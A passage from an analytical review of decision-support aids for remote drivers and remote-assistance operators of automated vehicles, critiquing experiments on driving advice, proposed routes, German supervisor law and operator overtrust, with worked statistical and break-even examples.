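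Each task began with a few seconds of automated driving, after which a light on the screen turned red and the participant could take control. Participants completed six tasks with advice and six without. Each set had three overtaking tasks followed by three at traffic lights. Half the participants, chosen at random, had the advice first, to reduce the practice effects that made some of the display experiments hard to interpret.

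In training, participants practised driving through traffic lights both with and without advice, but they practised overtaking only with it. They later had to overtake without advice, which they had not practised, and this could have made the advice look more useful than it was.

| Measure | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 40.77 | 47.55 |
| Red-light violations per participant | 0.18 | 0.82 |
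| Rated efficiency of overtaking (1–7) | 5.12 | 4.79 |
| Rated safety of overtaking (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.73 |
| Collisions in 66 overtaking tasks | 15 | 15 |
| Average braking time, overtaking | 3.23 seconds | 3.75 seconds |
| Average braking time, traffic lights | 4.42 seconds | 3.53 seconds |

The clearest benefit was at traffic lights, where the averages correspond to four red-light violations with advice and 18 without. Three people who watched recordings of the overtakes rated them as more efficient when the driver had received advice. The recordings hid the arrows and triangles, so the raters could not favor drivers just for having the aid. They also rated safety slightly higher with advice, but that difference was not statistically significant.

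The number of collisions did not change. Trabelsi and colleagues call the number low, but 15 collisions in 66 tasks is more than one in five, and they had given avoiding collisions by far the most weight of any goal. The numbers are too small to show that advice has no effect. If the collisions were independent events, the data would be compatible with advice that halved the collision rate or doubled it. They also set out to count collisions at the traffic lights but do not report the result. This omission is significant because, as they note elsewhere, a driver who stops suddenly may be hit from behind.

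Participants found the advice helpful, rating it 4.36 on a five-point scale for helping them make the right decision when overtaking and 4.68 at traffic lights. They were less sure that it was safe enough, rating it 3.5 for overtaking and 3.82 for traffic lights.

### Which parts of the job felt easier

Participants completed the workload questionnaire after each set of six tasks, so their answers combine overtaking and traffic lights. With advice, scores fell from 154 to 96 for mental demand, from 135 to 82 for frustration and from 173 to 137 for effort. The advice did not give drivers more time to act, and the score for time pressure was slightly higher with it, at 104 compared with 98, a difference well within chance.

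These scores exceed 100, apparently because the researchers multiplied each rating by its NASA-TLX weight. A fall from 154 to 96 could therefore mean that participants found the tasks less mentally demanding, that they chose mental demand less often in the paired comparisons, or both. Because the total number of choices is fixed, participants who chose mental demand less often must have chosen another scale more often. The unweighted ratings would show which of these explanations is right.

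### What two-sided tests would show

A one-tailed test checks for a difference in one direction only, here usually an improvement. A two-tailed test also checks whether advice makes things worse, and its p-value is twice as large when the result goes the way the researchers expected. The two-tailed test is fairer here because advice can plausibly do harm. Trabelsi and colleagues warn that incorrect or excessive recommendations can increase a driver's workload.

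They specify one-tailed tests only for red-light violations and for braking while overtaking, but the other tests were probably one-tailed too. If the p-value of .358 for time pressure came from a two-tailed paired test, participants' scores with and without advice would have to correlate at about .96, and people rarely answer a workload questionnaire that consistently. A one-tailed test implies a more believable correlation of about .73. The last column below doubles every p-value on the assumption that all the tests were one-tailed.

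| Result | Reported p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer red-light violations | .005 | .010 |
| Less frustration | .005 | .010 |
| Lower overall workload | .014 | .028 |
| Lower mental demand | .024 | .048 |
| Less effort | .032 | .064 |
| Less braking while overtaking | .034 | .068 |
| Higher rated efficiency | .036 | .072 |

At the usual threshold of .05, the results for red lights and overall workload would remain significant, but neither improvement in overtaking would. A rise in the p-value from .036 to .072 does not show that there is no effect, but the case for advice on overtaking was already weak. It rests on a difference of a third of a point on a seven-point scale and half a second less braking.

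The paper reports 11 tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The strictest common correction would require a p-value below about .0045, and none of the two-sided results is that low. That correction is overly strict for measures that overlap, as the workload scales do. Still, the number of tests is a good reason to want a second experiment before relying on any single result.

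Without advice, participants averaged 0.82 red-light violations with a standard deviation of 1.22, so some must have run several lights while many ran none. A few careless drivers may account for much of the difference between driving with and without advice. The paper does not report how many participants improved, got worse or stayed the same, which would help settle this.

### When braking is good and when it is bad

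People who received advice braked less while overtaking, which Trabelsi and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of better planning and more efficient driving. They also braked more at traffic lights, which the researchers interpret as a sign of caution, although they acknowledge that poorer planning could also explain it.

Both readings could be correct, because good driving requires different amounts of braking in different situations. But if either more or less braking can count in the aid's favour, braking time cannot show whether the aid works. The increased braking at traffic lights also has a simpler explanation. Drivers have to brake to stop at a red light, so preventing violations would increase braking even if nobody became more cautious.

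Hard braking would be more informative. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a study of remote driving on real roads, treats harsh driving events as possible precursors to interventions by a safety driver. Avoiding emergency braking was also one of the advisor's goals. The simulator recorded the car's state every 45 milliseconds, so the researchers could probably still work out how often participants braked hard.

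### What happens when the advice is wrong

No condition in the experiment gave deliberately wrong advice, so the results cannot show whether participants checked the green arrow against the traffic or simply obeyed it. Workload could therefore have fallen partly because participants trusted the advice too much.

The rules probably produced some bad advice by accident, for instance when a car in the left lane accelerated. But the paper doesn't report how often the advice was right, how often participants followed it, or how many of the 15 collisions with advice came just after a green arrow. If most of them did, the software may have caused some crashes while preventing others, and the equal totals would hide both effects.

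Research on driver aids often doesn't test how people respond when the aid is wrong. *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* notes that two earlier simulator studies, which marked hazards with boxes, included no invalid cues. It attributes this to a lack of time, since a simulator session can't fit the dozens or hundreds of trials common in laboratory psychology. A smaller test would still have been possible here, because one wrong recommendation among each participant's six advised tasks would have given 22 cases to examine.

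Researchers would also have to be careful about what they tell participants. In *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), a simulator study of advice to ordinary drivers, participants were told to follow the advice unless they judged that it would make their driving unsafe or make them lose control of the vehicle. That instruction is reasonable for studying how people feel about taking advice, but high compliance under it would be weak evidence that they trusted the advice.

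The advisor also had the advantage of taking its information from the simulator. On a real road, it would have to rely on the vehicle's cameras, lidar and software, and a remote driver is often in control because those have failed to interpret a scene. If the vehicle has not detected a motorcycle in the left lane, the advisor will treat the lane as empty and may draw a green arrow across it.

### Tests since 2023

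Trabelsi and colleagues have made their code and some example videos public, but nobody seems to have published a replication or a later experiment that compares remote drivers with and without advice on what to do. Research from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on what drivers see and on their connection to the vehicle. This research helps identify which features of the original experiment a new one should change.

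Delay is probably the most important issue. The paper on the advisor mentions no added latency, but a car on a mobile network would always have some. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people remotely drove a simulated car past obstacles such as roadworks, pedestrians and a faulty level crossing. Even with no added delay, the system took about 0.41 seconds to show the result of a steering movement. With the added delays, this rose to roughly 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. Longer delays and poorer video each increased the load on drivers but had modest effects on their driving.

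All those delays are longer than the 0.25-second margin in the advisor's overtaking rule. At 90 kilometres an hour, a car covers 15 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a gap that is just large enough when the software calculates the advice might close before the driver's command reaches the car. The software would need to add the delay to its estimate of how long the driver will take.

A poor connection could also make advice more useful. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found that when they added 0.3 seconds of delay but kept the better of two video qualities, drivers' speed stayed within two kilometres an hour of the best case. They could not show this with the poorer video. An arrow or a stop sign needs very little data, and software on the vehicle can work from the original camera images, so poor video on the driver's screen would not degrade its advice. The driver would then depend on the advice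 more and have less chance of noticing a mistake in it. An experiment that varied advice and video quality together could measure both effects.

*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) uses a design that would suit an experiment on real-time advice. Its 29 participants drove a simulated urban route with overtaking, traffic lights, pedestrian crossings and gaps in traffic under three conditions: a delay of 0.05 seconds, a delay of 0.15 seconds, and the longer delay with a predictive display. The first condition shows how well people drive with a good connection, so researchers can judge how much of the lost performance an aid restores. They could test an advisor in the same way by replacing the predictive display with advice.

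Tests with a real vehicle could remove other limits of simulator tests. For *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people, most of them university students, drove a full-scale vehicle remotely round an obstacle course with each of three displays. The researchers measured how far the vehicle strayed from a reference path recorded in advance, which does not depend on how fast each person drove. The same approach could show whether advice improves steering round an obstacle, but not whether a driver was right to overtake in traffic, because overtaking has no single correct path.

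Trabelsi and colleagues list several limitations, including the keyboard, the fine weather and the fact that participants could not feel the car move. The lack of motion may matter less than expected, since *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), carried out by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with Delft University of Technology, found that simulating the vehicle's motion brought no measurable advantage in slow driving. However, that finding is weak evidence about overtaking on a motorway. The keyboard is a greater concern because arrow keys make smooth steering difficult. This may help explain why participants crashed so often, and some of those crashes may have had nothing to do with the decision to overtake.

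When to give advice is also an open question. The advisor makes a new decision at each moment and does not plan when its advice would be most useful. Srinivasan and colleagues, who tested boxes around hazards, plan to study timing using scenes from the CARLA driving simulator.

### Advising the driver or correcting the input

Software that can determine what a driver should do could also do some of it directly. *GoonDAE* (2022) describes a system for off-road remote driving that treats an unskilled driver's steering and acceleration as a skilled driver's with random errors added. It estimates these errors and removes them before the commands take effect. In tests, unskilled drivers drove more steadily with this help, and the system could prevent crashes. The researchers left the effects of delay and workload for later study.

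*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) describes a form of shared control that gives software more authority. The controller ultimately determines steering and speed, so the system also has to show the driver the controller's planned actions. Otherwise, the driver and controller may work against each other.

Software that corrects the driver's commands doesn't have to wait for the driver to respond to advice, but its mistakes are more dangerous because no one has to agree to them. Trabelsi and colleagues see the driver's freedom to refuse advice as an extra check on it. How well that check works depends on how well the driver can see the scene and how willing they are to disagree with the software.

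The choice looks different for the two situations they studied. They suggest that advice worked better at traffic lights because the driver only had to notice the light and stop, which made the reason for the advice obvious. But a vehicle that can recognise a red light reliably enough to advise stopping could often stop by itself. There is a better reason to keep a person involved in overtaking, because a human driver may notice that a car in the next lane is about to speed up, but the experiment found little evidence that advice helped there.

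## Suggested routes and manoeuvres that the operator approves

An operator helping a stopped vehicle usually has longer to judge a suggestion than a remote driver, who may have only a second or two to judge advice to overtake. Software therefore has time to work out a complete route round the obstacle and wait for the operator's decision, after which the vehicle's own system does the driving. The experts at the Munich workshop expected such proposals to save time and effort. Brecht and colleagues' review found no experiment that compared them with another method, but researchers have since published one.

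### From proposal to movement

The shuttle that stopped behind a delivery van can serve again as an example. With this kind of aid, the operator and the shuttle go through five steps:

1. The shuttle sends an assistance request and computes one or more routes past the van.
2. The operator's screen shows the routes, along with video and other data about the scene.
3. The operator accepts a route, changes it or rejects them all.
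4. The shuttle checks the answer against what its sensors detect at that moment.
5. If the route is still acceptable, the shuttle drives it under its own control while the operator watches. Otherwise it stays where it is and asks again.

The check in step 4 guards against changes since the request, such as a cyclist riding into the gap. It protects less well against a mistake in the original proposal. If the shuttle missed a cable lying across the gap when it planned the route, it will probably miss it again a few seconds later, so the operator has to notice the cable.

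Systems differ in how much they leave to the operator. The simplest proposal is a yes-or-no question, like the confirmation checks that Waymo's vehicles may request at traffic signals without power. If the system offers three routes, the operator has to compare them. If the operator can also edit a route, they can change one part of it, for example to leave more room beside the van's open door, instead of having to reject a route that is nearly right.

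### How the Munich planner gets past a parked van

A vehicle often stops at an obstacle it has plenty of room to pass, because every way past lies outside its operational design domain. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) describes a planner that temporarily relaxes some of the vehicle's limits, looks for routes that then become possible, and labels each route with the limits it relaxes. The operator can see, for instance, that one route crosses a solid line and another uses a pavement.

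Earlier planners also offered a choice of paths. In 2014, Hosseini and colleagues generated possible paths through the free space that a lidar measured, then grouped similar ones so that the operator saw a few distinct options. Their software had no information about the vehicle's destination, so a path could avoid an obstacle but lead in the wrong direction. Schitz and colleagues later made the computation faster, but Majstorović and Diermeyer considered both methods hard to combine with an automated driving system.

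Their own planner works as follows:

1. The vehicle adds the van, and anything else blocking the road, to its detailed map.
2. It enlarges the area in which it may plan. Normally it uses only regular roads. The enlarged area can include bus driveways, parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and the far side of a solid line.
3. A search through the segments of the map finds the best few routes to the destination. The usual number is three, because too many options could overwhelm the operator.
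4. A second search turns each route into a path that the vehicle can physically follow. A car cannot move sideways, so this search can include reversing and turning in a tight space.
5. The operator sees the paths in a three-dimensional view with their labels. The path with the lowest cost appears in green, but the operator can choose another.
6. The vehicle checks the operator's choice. If the choice is valid, the vehicle drives the path, and if not, it reports an error and searches again.
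7. Once past the van, the vehicle restores its normal map and limits.

The planner relaxes only the limits that concern the road, traffic rules and permitted zones, and leaves those for objects, weather and network connection unchanged. The vehicle can make a minimal risk manoeuvre at any point and ask for help again.

The cost of moving from map segment *i* to the next segment *j* combines distance with how acceptable the segment is:

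c(i, j) = w₁d(i, j) + w₂ / p(i).

Here *d* is the distance, *p* is the preference value of the segment, and the two weights set how much each part counts. Route planning favours segments with high preference values. In the simulations, the order of preference was bus driveway, parking area, pavement, unpaved ground and crossing a solid line.

The following figures for the shuttle and the van are invented, but they keep that order. The distance weight is 1 and the preference weight is 30. For simplicity, each route has one segment.

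| Route past the van | Limit on the label | Length | Preference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the oncoming lane | Solid line | 30 m | 1 | 30 + 30/1 = 60 |
| Along the pavement | Pavement | 32 m | 3 | 32 + 30/3 = 42 |
| Through a car park | Parking area | 80 m | 4 | 80 + 30/4 = 87.5 |

The planner would show the pavement route in green. Most human drivers would probably wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and cross the line. An operator who sees a clear lane and a shop doorway that opens on to the pavement should choose the route across the solid line. The labels make the difference between the two routes easy to spot.

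If the designers raised the preference value for crossing a solid line from 1 to 5, the cost of that route would fall to 36 and the route would turn green. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on numbers the designers chose in advance. Majstorović and Diermeyer say expert workshops should help settle which limits the planner may relax and how.

The published formula can also make the planner favour a segment that breaks two limits over one that breaks only one, because it adds together the preference values of all the relaxed limits in a segment. With an invented value of 2 for unpaved ground, an unpaved car park would have a preference of 4 + 2 = 6 and a preference cost of 5, compared with 7.5 for a paved car park. This conflicts with the researchers' suggestion that the number of relaxed limits could count when ranking the paths. Adding a separate cost for each limit would avoid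 the problem, as the unpaved car park's preference cost would then be 7.5 for the parking area plus 15 for the unpaved ground.

Majstorović and Diermeyer tested the planner only in simulation, on fairly simple scenes. In one, it found two paths round an obstacle and highlighted the one over a parking area. The software used for that test could not drive automatically, so the researchers set the destination by hand. They also connected the planner to Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, where it proposed a single path that relaxed two limits. No operators took part in the tests. The researchers expected operators to decide faster and feel less stress if they did not have to construct paths themselves, and planned further studies to test this.

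They make the vehicle responsible for driving and safety, and the operator responsible for the legality of leaving the operational design domain. In the van example, the operator cannot judge legality without also judging safety, because whether crossing the line is justifiable depends partly on whether anything is coming the other way.

### What German law requires

German law requires vehicles to make such proposals. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas under a Technical Supervisor. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), Section 1e requires a vehicle in a minimal risk state to be able to propose possible manoeuvres ("mögliche Fahrmanöver vorzuschlagen"). The vehicle must also give the supervisor data for assessing the situation.

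The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) gives the transport committee's wording of Section 1f, which requires the supervisor to assess an alternative manoeuvre and clear the vehicle for it ("zu bewerten und das Kraftfahrzeug hierfür freizuschalten"). This duty applies once the vehicle has signalled the manoeuvre, if its data allow the supervisor to assess the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.

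Together, the two rules require manufacturers to build in the suggest-and-approve cycle. Live video alone would not be enough, because the vehicle must also suggest a manoeuvre. Under the conditions, the supervisor does not have to approve a manoeuvre blindly, for example when the picture is too poor to show whether the oncoming lane is clear.

The law requires the vehicle to follow traffic rules by itself and to enter a minimal risk state if it would otherwise break them. A solid line can therefore cause the shuttle to stop and request clearance. The committee's clause makes clearance depend on road safety and does not mention traffic rules, so it leaves open whether a supervisor may approve crossing the line.

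The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk state. The check therefore has a clear purpose, whereas the published Munich algorithm includes a validity check without defining what counts as valid. The rule also implies that supervisors can specify their own manoeuvres instead of choosing from the vehicle's list.

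A supervisor who negligently fails in these duties can be liable for the harm. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the law presumes that a driver was at fault but does not presume this of a supervisor. The vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault and, as the Library of Congress (2021) explains, must take out liability insurance for the supervisor. An operator still has good reason to look before approving, but an injured person can get compensation without proving that the operator was negligent.

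Germany's 2021 law did not provide for remote driving. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) sums up the law's approach as "No driver" and "No remote driving". A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving since 2025, which could give some services another way to move a vehicle that proposes no useful route or manoeuvre.

The clause on proposals shows that German legislators wanted vehicles to help supervisors decide, but it does not specify how many proposals a vehicle must make or how good they must be. Experiments are needed to find out whether proposals lead to better decisions.

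### A comparison at simulated roadworks

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared one method in which software proposes the path with two in which the operator creates it. The 23 participants had an average age of about 24 and no experience of remote operation. They used a mouse and keyboard to guide simulated vehicles, seen from above, through roadworks on a three-lane road.

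With path planning, the software continuously offered up to three paths ahead, and participants clicked on one. They used the mouse to place points in waypoint guidance and to draw the path in trajectory guidance. In all three methods, the vehicle controlled its own speed and avoided collisions. Only path planning tests an automated aid that proposes an action, and the other two methods serve as comparisons.

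Participants used each method with one, two, three and four simultaneous requests, for a total of 30 requests per person. The researchers varied the order and gave participants 120 seconds to deal with all the requests in each trial.

| Measure (average) | Software proposes paths | Operator places waypoints | Operator draws path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 20-point scales) | 6.06 | 7.95 | 9.74 |
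| System Usability Scale (0–100) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Distance from lane centre, summed along the route | 95.7 m | 131.8 m | 129.7 m |
| Satisfaction (lower is better) | −1.20 | −0.52 | −0.01 |

Participants ranked path planning first, waypoints second and drawing last. Path planning differed statistically significantly from each of the other methods in workload and usability. Vehicles waited the least for attention with path planning and the most with drawing.

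Participants resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw, and the gap grew sharply with four requests. The number of inputs each method required helps explain this. Each vehicle had to cover 600 metres, which took at least three choices with path planning, seven inputs with waypoints or ten with drawing at the normal zoom level. Four vehicles would therefore need at least 12 choices, 28 waypoint inputs or 40 drawn sections. In 120 seconds, that leaves ten seconds for each choice but only three for each drawn section. These figures are only a guide, because participants could zoom out to reduce the number of inputs.

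The experiment gives good evidence that proposals reduce the work of entering a long route, but less evidence about whether they improve the operator's judgement. Software that suggests paths along the lanes will keep vehicles near the lane centre whether or not the operator understands the scene, so the smaller deviation partly measures how well the software draws paths.

The result also seems to contradict the experts in Munich, who preferred to have the operator mark the waypoints at roadworks. The findings probably differ because the roadworks considered in the workshop were missing from the map, whereas Colley and colleagues assumed that the vehicle could still plan a path but lacked permission or confidence to drive it.

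Colley and colleagues describe their results as a best case. Their simulation had no latency, and the participants were young people who played video games for an average of 13 hours a week. They worked in short trials on one nearly straight road.

### Why the preferred method appears to have lower satisfaction

Participants were more satisfied with path planning than with the other two methods, although the paper's abstract says it had the highest usability "but lower satisfaction". Colley and colleagues marked their satisfaction scale "lower is better", and path planning had the lowest average. Their results section describes the other two methods as significantly worse.

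In the abstract, the researchers seem to have treated the lower number as lower satisfaction. That would mean participants were least satisfied with the method they ranked first, found easiest to use and rated lowest for workload. The researchers have published the anonymised data, so others can check how they scored the scale.

The discussion contains a similar mistake about the number of requests. Lower satisfaction scores are better, and the average was −0.86 with one request and −0.47 with two, so people were less satisfied with two. The paper concludes that they were most satisfied with two, and on that basis narrows its recommendation to two simultaneous requests, from a range of one to three. Average workload also rose from 5.50 with one request to 7.77 with two. The experiment shows that people can handle two requests at once in these conditions, but not that they prefer it.

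### Methods in which the operator supplies the answer

*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, a study by Nick, Käppler and Deml in Karlsruhe, also compared three forms of remote assistance, none of which included a proposed route. Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 watched recordings of six scenes, including junctions, narrow streets and roadworks, then gave instructions on a touchscreen with a pen. In perception modification, they classified the obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving object. In the other two methods, they drew a path or placed waypoints.

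| Measure (average) | Classify the obstacle | Draw a path | Place waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1–21) | 4.98 | 6.91 | 6.21 |
| User experience score | 4.94 | 5.26 | 4.81 |
| Time from accepting the request to submitting an answer | 28.1 s | 33.6 s | 36.3 s |

According to the paper's abstract, neither workload nor usability differed significantly between the methods, but the results section reports significant differences in both. Workload was lower for classifying an obstacle than for drawing (p = .042) or placing waypoints (p = .030), and drawing scored higher than waypoints for user experience (p = .012). The differences in time could easily be due to chance (p = .135).

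A test of a simplified prototype with 18 people is too little evidence for Nick and colleagues' conclusion that designers should drop waypoints, especially since the participants at the simulated roadworks found waypoints easier than drawing. The tasks may explain the disagreement. Drawing one short line with a pen is quick and natural, while dragging a mouse along hundreds of metres of road for several vehicles is tedious.

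The Karlsruhe study did not test proposals, but its timings suggest how much time they could save. Choosing one of three buttons took about 28 seconds, only five to eight seconds less than entering a path, so operators seem to have spent most of that time watching the video and understanding the scene. If software proposes a path, the operator doesn't have to draw it, but one who still checks the scene properly will save only a few seconds on a short route. Operators who save much more than that may not be checking properly.

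That estimate is rough because participants saw the same six scenes with every method and became faster as they went on. The scenes were also recordings, so participants did not see a vehicle carry out their instructions and did not have to correct a bad path.

Tener and Lanir's command-based interface lies between these approaches. The operator gives a high-level instruction and the vehicle decides how to carry it out. A fixed menu of commands makes the instruction easy to enter but leaves the choice to the operator. The menu provides automated decision support only if software selects or recommends commands to suit the scene. Nick and colleagues say that a tablet interface Tener and Lanir published in 2023 proposes manoeuvres for the operator to select.

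For *Guiding, Not Driving*, Tener and Lanir built a detailed simulation that took 14 experts through three complete scenarios. The abstract describes operators giving instructions but does not specify whether software recommended them. The experts judged only this interface, so the study does not measure how much automated suggestions add.

### When none of the suggestions is right

A planner can fail to help in several ways. It may find no route, in which case the Munich algorithm reports "Zero candidates found". This is inconvenient, but the operator knows they need another method.

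The operator's task is harder when all three routes the planner offers are unsuitable. For example, the van's driver may have stacked boxes on the pavement while a lorry is approaching in the other lane. If the operator rejects every route and the vehicle searches again with the same map and preferences, it will probably produce much the same routes. The operator needs a way to tell the planner what was wrong, such as "not the pavement", or to place the waypoints themselves.

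The display should include waiting and calling a field operator as options, alongside the suggested paths. If the van's driver is closing the doors, for example, the best decision may be to wait half a minute, which the remote operator can't select on a screen that offers only paths.

None of the comparisons tested these cases. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that their version of path planning always offered at least one correct path. The Karlsruhe participants received no proposals to reject, and the Munich planner's tests involved no operators. The good results for suggestions therefore come from conditions in which a correct option was always available.

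Colley and colleagues recommend suggested paths as the default, with waypoint guidance for cases the suggestions do not cover. Operators must also know that the alternative exists. Their path-planning method already included three reversing paths, shown when the user held down the shift key, yet one participant suggested adding a way to drive backwards. If people forget a fallback during a two-minute exercise, they could easily fail to use it during a real problem.

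Bad suggestions also cost time. Suppose that drawing a route takes *u* seconds and comparing the suggestions with the scene takes *c* seconds. If a share *q* of requests comes with a correct suggestion, and the operator always recognises whether it is correct, the average time saved per request is

qu − c.

Suppose an operator takes three seconds to compare the suggested routes. On a short route that takes eight seconds to draw, the aid saves about four seconds per request if it is right 90% of the time, but adds about half a second if it is right only 30% of the time. On a long route that takes a minute to draw, even the less accurate aid saves 15 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, but suggestions are probably most useful for long or complicated routes.

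The calculation leaves out the harm from accepting a wrong suggestion, which could outweigh any time saved. To measure both, researchers could repeat the roadworks experiment and include some requests where every suggested path is wrong. They would record how long participants took to reject the suggestions, how often participants switched to waypoints, and how many vehicles they sent the wrong way.

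## Overtrust and other errors that aids can cause

An aid can lead an operator to approve a bad route. It can also cause errors by failing to report something, raising too many false alarms or leaving the operator with too little to do. Researchers have studied such errors for decades in aviation, process control and other fields, but hardly at all in remote operation, so most of the evidence comes from people doing other jobs.

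### Four kinds of error

The most obvious error is following wrong advice. Suppose a planner suggests driving a shuttle along the pavement to get past a parked van, where a pub has opened its cellar hatch for a delivery. The hatch is visible on the video, but the operator has approved a hundred good routes that week and approves this one too.

An operator can also miss a problem because the aid did not report it. A shuttle might pull up at a bus stop with its rear across a cycle lane. The software treats this as an ordinary passenger stop and raises no alert, so the operator never opens the video and does not see cyclists swerving into traffic.

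False alarms can lead an operator to ignore an aid even when it is correct. For example, an operator who has dismissed 30 alerts about vehicles waiting at red lights might dismiss the next one unread, when that vehicle is waiting at a signal that has failed.

Operators can lose skill or awareness when they are inactive. Someone who has spent months approving routes may be slow to place waypoints when the planner finds no route through unmapped roadworks. Awareness can fade within a shift, so an operator who has not looked at a vehicle for half an hour has to work out the scene from scratch. A presentation hosted by NASA compares the loss of manual skill with forgetting long division after years of using a calculator.

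*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, which means checking too little because the automation usually works. Other researchers use "automation bias" for both. The two errors need different safeguards, because an operator can check a wrong route but has nothing to prompt a check when an alert is missing.

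Each error also needs its own test.

| Error | What an experiment would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The share of wrong suggestions that operators approve |
| Missing an unreported problem | The share of unreported problems that operators notice, compared with people who have no aid |
| Ignoring a correct alert | The share of genuine alerts that operators act on as false alarms become more common |
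| Losing skill or awareness | Performance after the aid stops working, compared with people who never had it |

### When an imperfect aid still helps

An aid that is sometimes wrong can still improve an operator's decisions on average. Let *p₀* be the operator's accuracy without the aid, *p₁* their accuracy when the advice is correct and *p₂* their accuracy when it is wrong. If the advice is correct for a share *r* of requests, accuracy with the aid is

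rp₁ + (1 − r)p₂.

The aid helps if this is higher than *p₀*. Subtracting *p₂* from both sides gives r(p₁ − p₂) > p₀ − p₂. As long as correct advice leads to better decisions than wrong advice, the condition becomes

r > (p₀ − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂).

As a hypothetical example, suppose an operator decides correctly on 85% of requests when working alone, 97% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. The break-even reliability is (0.85 − 0.45) / (0.97 − 0.45), or about 0.77, so the aid improves the operator's accuracy only if it is right more than about 77% of the time.

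The answer depends as much on the operator as on the software. All three operators in this table are invented.

| Operator | Accuracy alone | With correct advice | With wrong advice | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches some wrong advice | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Approves everything | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Catches most wrong advice | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

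An operator who approves everything is as accurate as the aid, so the aid helps only if it is more accurate than the operator would be alone. Even an aid that is wrong more than half the time can help an operator who catches most of the wrong advice, at least if checking takes no extra time or effort.

Even an aid well above the break-even point causes some errors. If the first operator handles 1,000 requests alone, 150 decisions will be wrong. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, that falls to about 56. But the aid will give wrong advice on 50 requests, and the operator will get about 28 of those wrong. Working alone, the operator would probably have got only seven or eight of them wrong. The aid therefore prevents about 114 errors and causes about 20. Anyone harmed by one of those 20 could fairly say that the operator would have done better without the aid.

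The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. Let *c₀*, *c₁* and *c₂* be the average cost of an error made without the aid, with correct advice and with wrong advice. The aid reduces the expected cost if

r(1 − p₁)c₁ + (1 − r)(1 − p₂)c₂ < (1 − p₀)c₀.

If errors made with wrong advice cost more overall than errors made with correct advice, this gives

r > [(1 − p₂)c₂ − (1 − p₀)c₀] / [(1 − p₂)c₂ − (1 − p₁)c₁].

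With the first operator's accuracy and some invented costs, the break-even reliability changes a great deal.

| Invented case | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors cost the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Wrong advice leads to riskier manoeuvres | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Wrong advice leads to some serious crashes | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Other errors leave vehicles stuck in live traffic | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.51 |

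A hesitant operator working without an aid may err mostly by leaving a safely parked vehicle waiting. If wrong advice leads the same operator to send vehicles into oncoming traffic, 95% reliability is not enough. The last row shows the opposite case, in which the operator's own errors are dangerous and wrong advice mostly causes detours.

For both formulas, researchers have to measure *p₀* on the same mix of requests as the aid, because software is most likely to be wrong in scenes that people also find difficult. *p₂* can also change as an aid improves, because people tend to check it less and may catch fewer of the mistakes that remain.

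Nobody can yet work out the break-even point for a real remote operator's aid, because neither the experiment on advice to remote drivers nor the one at simulated roadworks produced a usable value for *p₂*.

### How people adjust to an aid's reliability

Wickens and Colcombe, who tested the aircraft collision alerts, summarise earlier research on aids that diagnose a situation. When the aid is more reliable than the person, a person using it does better than they would alone, but worse than if they always followed it. As reliability falls, people depend on the aid less. But when reliability is below about 75%, they may keep depending on it when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe cite sources for this threshold that include a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. The threshold is close to the 77% in the invented example only by coincidence, since the break-even point varies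 with the task and the person.

In a meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, Schuler (2024) separated following an aid blindly from cross-checking, in which a person consults other information before deciding. People followed alarms blindly more often when a larger share of alarms were genuine, with a regression coefficient of .74. They also accepted silence more often when a larger share of silences were correct (.89). People cross-checked less often as these shares rose, with coefficients of −.52 for alarms and −.90 for silence.

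If these are ordinary slopes, as the notation suggests, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of genuine alarms goes with a rise of about seven points in blind compliance. This behaviour is sensible on the whole, but it means that the people with the best aids are the least likely to look at the video. When alarms are unreliable, many people check them, which is much safer than ignoring them.

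Schuler then ran a laboratory experiment with 125 people in five groups, each with an aid of different reliability. Participants looked for threats in images while keeping a cursor on target. Feedback after each trial helped them adjust to the aid, and their behaviour moved towards a theoretical optimum that Schuler had calculated. In a related experiment, participants gave up some accuracy in finding threats to focus more on the cursor.

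Following an aid without checking can therefore be a deliberate choice by people with too much to do. A company that rewards operators for clearing requests quickly gives them a reason to make the same choice. Remote operators may also adjust less well than Schuler's participants, because they get poorer feedback. An operator who approves a detour and moves on to the next vehicle may never learn that a shorter route was free, or that a cyclist had to brake.

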